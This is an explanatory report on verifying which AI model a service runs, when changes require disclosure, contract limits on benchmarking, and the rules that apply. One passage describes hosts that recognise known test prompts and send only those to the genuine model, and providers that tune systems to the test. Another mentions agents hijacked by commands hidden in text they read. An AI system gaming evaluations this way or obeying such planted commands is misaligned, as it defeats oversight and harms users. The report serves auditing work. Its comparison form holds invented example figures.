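A content hash, such as the code Replicate gives each deployment, identifies an exact set of files. An evaluator who sees only the hash has to trust Replicate to run those files, and so can't use the hash to verify that a deployment is identical to the one tested earlier, although Abraham and Bucknall conclude that evaluators can. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the files, such as the hardware or a separate filter in front of the endpoint.

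Hashes can also help with secret instructions. Cai and colleagues suggest that standard methods for checking AI services might include cryptographic commitments, which let a company fix a text now and reveal it later. A deployer could do this in three steps:

1. Add a long random string to its instructions, so that nobody can find the text by guessing.
2. Compute the hash of the combined text and publish it with the date.
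3. Later, give an auditor the instructions and the random string. The auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

A match proves that the deployer had this exact text on the publication date. It does not prove that the product used it.

Hardware attestation comes closer to proving what a server runs. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that protects the software and data inside it from the rest of the machine. The chip signs a hash of what the host loads into this area, and a customer can compare it with the hash of the expected weights and software. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

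Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slows a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, it fell from 971 to 943, or 3%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. These slowdowns are modest, but the test did not cover large models running across many chips.

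Attestation can identify a model only if the developer publishes a hash of the weights and outsiders can inspect the serving software. Otherwise, a matching measurement shows only that the same unknown system is still running. That would still help with comparisons over time, because it would rule out a change in the measured parts. Those parts include instructions and filters only if the company loads them into the sealed area and includes them in the measurement. The measurement would not cover a filter that a deployer runs on another server.

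Hosts could also disclose the probabilities a model gave to the tokens it chose. Cai and colleagues found that these are the strongest software evidence of which model is running, if the evaluator has a copy of the model to compare. In March 2025, seven of the 11 services they examined disclosed at least some of these probabilities, while Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Nebius and Mistral disclosed none. The probabilities varied slightly between chips and software versions even for the same weights, so small differences do not prove that a host switched models.

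### When a change should require disclosure

Companies also need to know which changes require more than a note in a log. Abraham and Bucknall say that rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without giving clear thresholds for behaviour. They propose three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Benchmark scores shift past a threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or the model gains a dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
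| **Drift** | Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| **Component** | The company changes the instructions, filters, search over stored documents, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a company knows when it edits its own instructions. It would have covered OpenAI's change to ChatGPT's system prompt on 27 April 2025. But it would not have revealed the start of Anthropic's routing error that August, because the company didn't yet know that requests were going to the wrong servers. The drift trigger is meant for such cases, but it would need a very large test to detect faults that affect few requests. On Amazon Bedrock, the error affected 0.18% of requests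 at its peak, so about two of 1,000 test prompts would have gone to the wrong servers.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. Choosing real ones involves a trade-off between missed changes and false alarms. Suppose that a system gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and a company tests it with 500 requests before and after each update. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the difference between the two results can be as large as

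√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 1.9 points.

With a two-point threshold, chance alone would then trigger an alert up to 29% of the time. A five-point threshold would reduce that to less than 1%, but would usually miss a real rise from 10% to 13%.

An overall threshold can also miss large changes in one type of harm. Google's update to Gemini during the Canadian audit barely changed the overall rate of successful attacks, but the rate fell sharply for self-harm and rose sharply for cyberbullying. A separate threshold for each category would have caught both changes, but using separate thresholds requires more test requests to keep false alarms rare.

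Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might tune their systems to the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest host could also recognise known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or giving outside testers secret ones. These measures would make cheating harder, but a test no longer measures drift if all its prompts change each time. Testers could keep some prompts secret and unchanged and replace the rest.

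The proposal works best for hosted models, because the provider controls the system. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them. It examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that almost all had a model card, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. About 61% had permissive open-source licences, which leave developers little room to add conditions such as a duty to keep records. A law could instead place that duty on whoever runs the model commercially, though regulators would still have to find those companies.

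Providers will probably resist the triggers because they increase costs, expose companies to more audits and make quick changes harder. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. But a chatbot's instructions may change far more often than an aircraft's design, so a full evaluation after every edit would be impractical and might discourage a company from fixing a dangerous fault quickly. Requiring only a log entry for routine edits largely avoids this problem.

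### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders can check a company's records against their own tests only if they are allowed to run those tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which might also cover some tests. Together AI, a host, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

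Cohere's and Together AI's terms mention benchmarking directly, so they should worry an evaluator more than the other five developers' clauses, which may not apply to a university or a customer that has no competing product. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and that press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. Since OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor. Uncertainty about whether the clauses apply could still discourage small organisations that cannot afford a legal dispute.

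The clauses probably exist mainly to stop competitors from using a model's answers to build their own models. Companies may also want to prevent rivals from publishing tests with settings chosen to make a product look bad, and to limit automated traffic that resembles an attack. These concerns are reasonable, but companies could address them more narrowly, for example by prohibiting customers from training models on the answers and requiring them to publish their test settings.

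Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in academic research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Excluding commercial work could leave out paid auditors, companies such as Artificial Analysis, and customers comparing hosts before they buy. Notifying the provider before the test would let it treat those requests specially, so notice should come after the tester has collected the answers. The protection should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a provider can stop a test by closing the account.

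### What law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers and deployers, but it uses these words differently from much of the industry. In the Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is that system's provider, even if another company trained the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a start-up builds a medical assistant on OpenAI's model and a clinic buys it, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the assistant and the clinic is the deployer.

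The official texts cover only parts of the minimum record:

| Text | Force | Items it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding | Documentation and evaluation results; reports of serious incidents for models that pose systemic risks |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Binding once these rules start to apply | Automatic logs, which providers and deployers must keep for at least six months if they control them |
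| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Model documentation, monitoring and reports of updates |
| NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations | Voluntary | How evaluators design, run and report tests |
| NIST's survey of monitoring | None; it describes problems | No required items |
| US practices for incident response | Voluntary | A definition of one kind of incident, and the collection and storage of evidence |

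None of the texts in the table requires companies to publish their exposure by type of use or an identifier for the whole served system. The Act's automatic logs could help an evaluator reconstruct use and errors, but only for high-risk systems, and six months is a short time for studying successive versions. The European Commission has suggested a computing-power threshold for when a change to a model counts as a substantial modification. Abraham and Bucknall note that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning. A company that rewrites the model's instructions does no training, so it could change its product's behaviour greatly without coming near the threshold.

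American guidance is newer but remains voluntary. NIST took comments on its draft benchmark practices until 31 March 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft document, which helps organisations design their own assessments from a set of tests and tools. NIST announced a third, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November. It is about measuring how much advanced AI increases what people can do. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who compares the safety of two companies' agents therefore has to combine advice from several documents.

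The most useful official text on incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security controls. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but say it may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the document also defines near-misses, and that an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it by hiding commands in text the agent read.

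If a developer and a deployer both used this definition, their counts would be easier to compare. They would need other definitions for chatbots that give dangerous advice and for attacks through hidden commands, which may be a larger problem for a deployer whose agent reads strangers' emails than for a developer testing in a closed environment.

The division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying it as future work. Until regulators settle it, a deployer's best option is to ask that its contract with the developer or host cover the missing items, including advance notice of changes and a version code with every answer.

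### A form for reporting a comparison

The form below fits on about a page. The example is invented and compares a developer's chat app with another company's homework app for teenagers, both built on the same model. Both apps received the same 400 harmful requests. The homework app alone failed on 24 of them, and the developer's app alone failed on 8. In the paired analysis, the homework app's failure rate is 4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

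The last entry should name the conclusions that readers are likely to draw without enough evidence, because a general warning that "more research is needed" would not stop a reader from blaming the wrong company.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the homework app give harmful answers more often than the developer's chat app when both use their default settings? |
| **Model version** | Both companies state that they use snapshot M4, released on 1 September 2026 |
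| **Checks on the version** | A behavioural test on 5 and 8 October found no difference between the homework app's model and M4 on the official endpoint; it would probably have missed a substitute that answered fewer than 30% of requests |
| **Known changes** | Deployer edited its instructions on 20 September; developer changed its filter on 28 September (both stated by the companies). History of the deployer's filter unknown |
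| **Test items** | 400 harmful requests and 200 harmless requests on similar subjects |
| **Procedure** | 150 requests a day from 5 to 8 October, sent to both apps within a minute; analysis plan dated 1 October |
| **Settings** | Company defaults, new accounts, no earlier conversations |
| **Errors** | Developer: none. Deployer: four, all answered after the one retry allowed |
| **Scoring** | One judge model that did not know which app wrote each answer; people checked all 32 disagreements and 50 other pairs |
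| **Harmful answers** | Developer: 20 of 400 (5%). Deployer: 36 of 400 (9%). Difference: 4 points, 95% interval 1.3 to 6.7 |
| **Difference on each day** | 2, 5, 3 and 6 points |
| **Harmless requests refused** | Developer: 6 of 200. Deployer: 5 of 200 |
| **Exposure in September** | Developer: 12 million sessions. Deployer: not disclosed |
| **Incidents in September** | Developer: nine harmful conversations found by monitoring. Deployer: five complaints from users |
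| **Stored records** | All requests, answers and scores, available to auditors for two years |
| **Funding and interests** | A school district paid for the test; neither company chose the requests |
| **What the data support** | On these requests and dates, the homework app gave harmful answers more often than the developer's app |
| **What the data cannot support** | "These data cannot show whether the deployer's choices caused the difference, whether the gap has grown since September, or which app has more incidents per session." |
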